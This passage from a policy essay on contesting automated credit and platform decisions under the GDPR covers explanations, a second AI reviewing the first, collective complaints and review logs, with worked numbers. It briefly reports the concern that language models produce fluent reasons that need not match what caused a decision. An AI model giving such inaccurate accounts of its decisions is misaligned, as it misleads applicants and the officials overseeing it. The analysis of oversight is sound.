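Explanations work best when the mistake is a factual one that the applicant can disprove, such as a debt wrongly listed as unpaid. Someone who learns that a short employment history counted against them cannot tell whether the program treats women worse if they took maternity leave, because finding out takes data on thousands of applicants. An explanation is also useful only if it describes what actually produced the decision. Language models can write fluent reasons for any result, and Pasquale fears that officials will simply sign them.

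A bank could send the explanation with the refusal and include a way to request a review on the same page. In the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, 40% of wrongly treated applicants asked for a review, and the final error rate was 4.3%. If a clear explanation raised that 40% to 60% and nobody else's behaviour changed, the reviewer would handle 100 more files and the error rate would fall to 3.9%.

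**A second AI as reviewer.** A second AI system could check every decision, which would be too expensive for people to do. Suppose the first system gets 5% of a million decisions wrong, and the second flags 60% of those errors and 2% of the correct decisions. It would flag 49,000 decisions, including 30,000 errors. At ten minutes each, about 51 full-time reviewers could examine the flagged decisions in a month. They would find an error in about three out of five, compared with one in twenty if they reviewed every decision.

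The result depends on the two systems making different mistakes. If they come from the same supplier, or learned from the same past decisions, the second may flag only 20% of the errors. The bank would then need 30 reviewers instead of 51, but 40,000 errors would pass unnoticed. The two systems will also agree on a wrong result if they rely on the same false record. A bank can measure the overlap by mixing the first system's past errors into the cases the second one checks.

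A second AI could also sort the requests for review. It could grant a request when the new evidence plainly settles the matter and pass the rest to a person, as Article 22(3) requires. If it granted 8,000 of the 20,000 monthly requests, the same 21 reviewers would have nearly 17 minutes for each of the others. Applicants would soon learn which documents the system accepts, so the bank would have to check some of the approvals for forged payslips. If the bank let the second AI reject requests as well, the process would be closer to Brazil's review without a person, or to Huq's well-calibrated machine decision.

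**Collective complaints.** A driver who loses an account and acts alone cannot tell whether software closed it, or compare the decision with other drivers' cases. The 171 French drivers whose complaints led to the Uber fine could compare theirs. Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, which spares each person the cost of a lawyer and makes it harder for a company to settle quietly with the few who persist. An organisation with hundreds of files can also show that a program treats one group worse, which an explanation of one decision will not reveal.

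The process is slow. The Uber decision came about six years after the complaint, far too late for a driver who needed that week's earnings. The process also depends on a union, a consumer group or a rights organisation taking an interest. Applicants for small loans rarely know one another and have no equivalent of a drivers' union.

Review on request could make collective action faster if the bank had to record why reviewers overturn decisions and report the totals to a regulator. If 2% of the 2,000 people refused because of the missing closing code ask for a review, the bank receives 40 requests, and reviewers who spot the error 40% of the time will correct 16. Unlike separate letters of apology, a log of 16 reversals with the same cause would point to the program as the source of the error. The bank could then reopen all 2,000 files, including those of the 1,960 people who never asked for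 a review.
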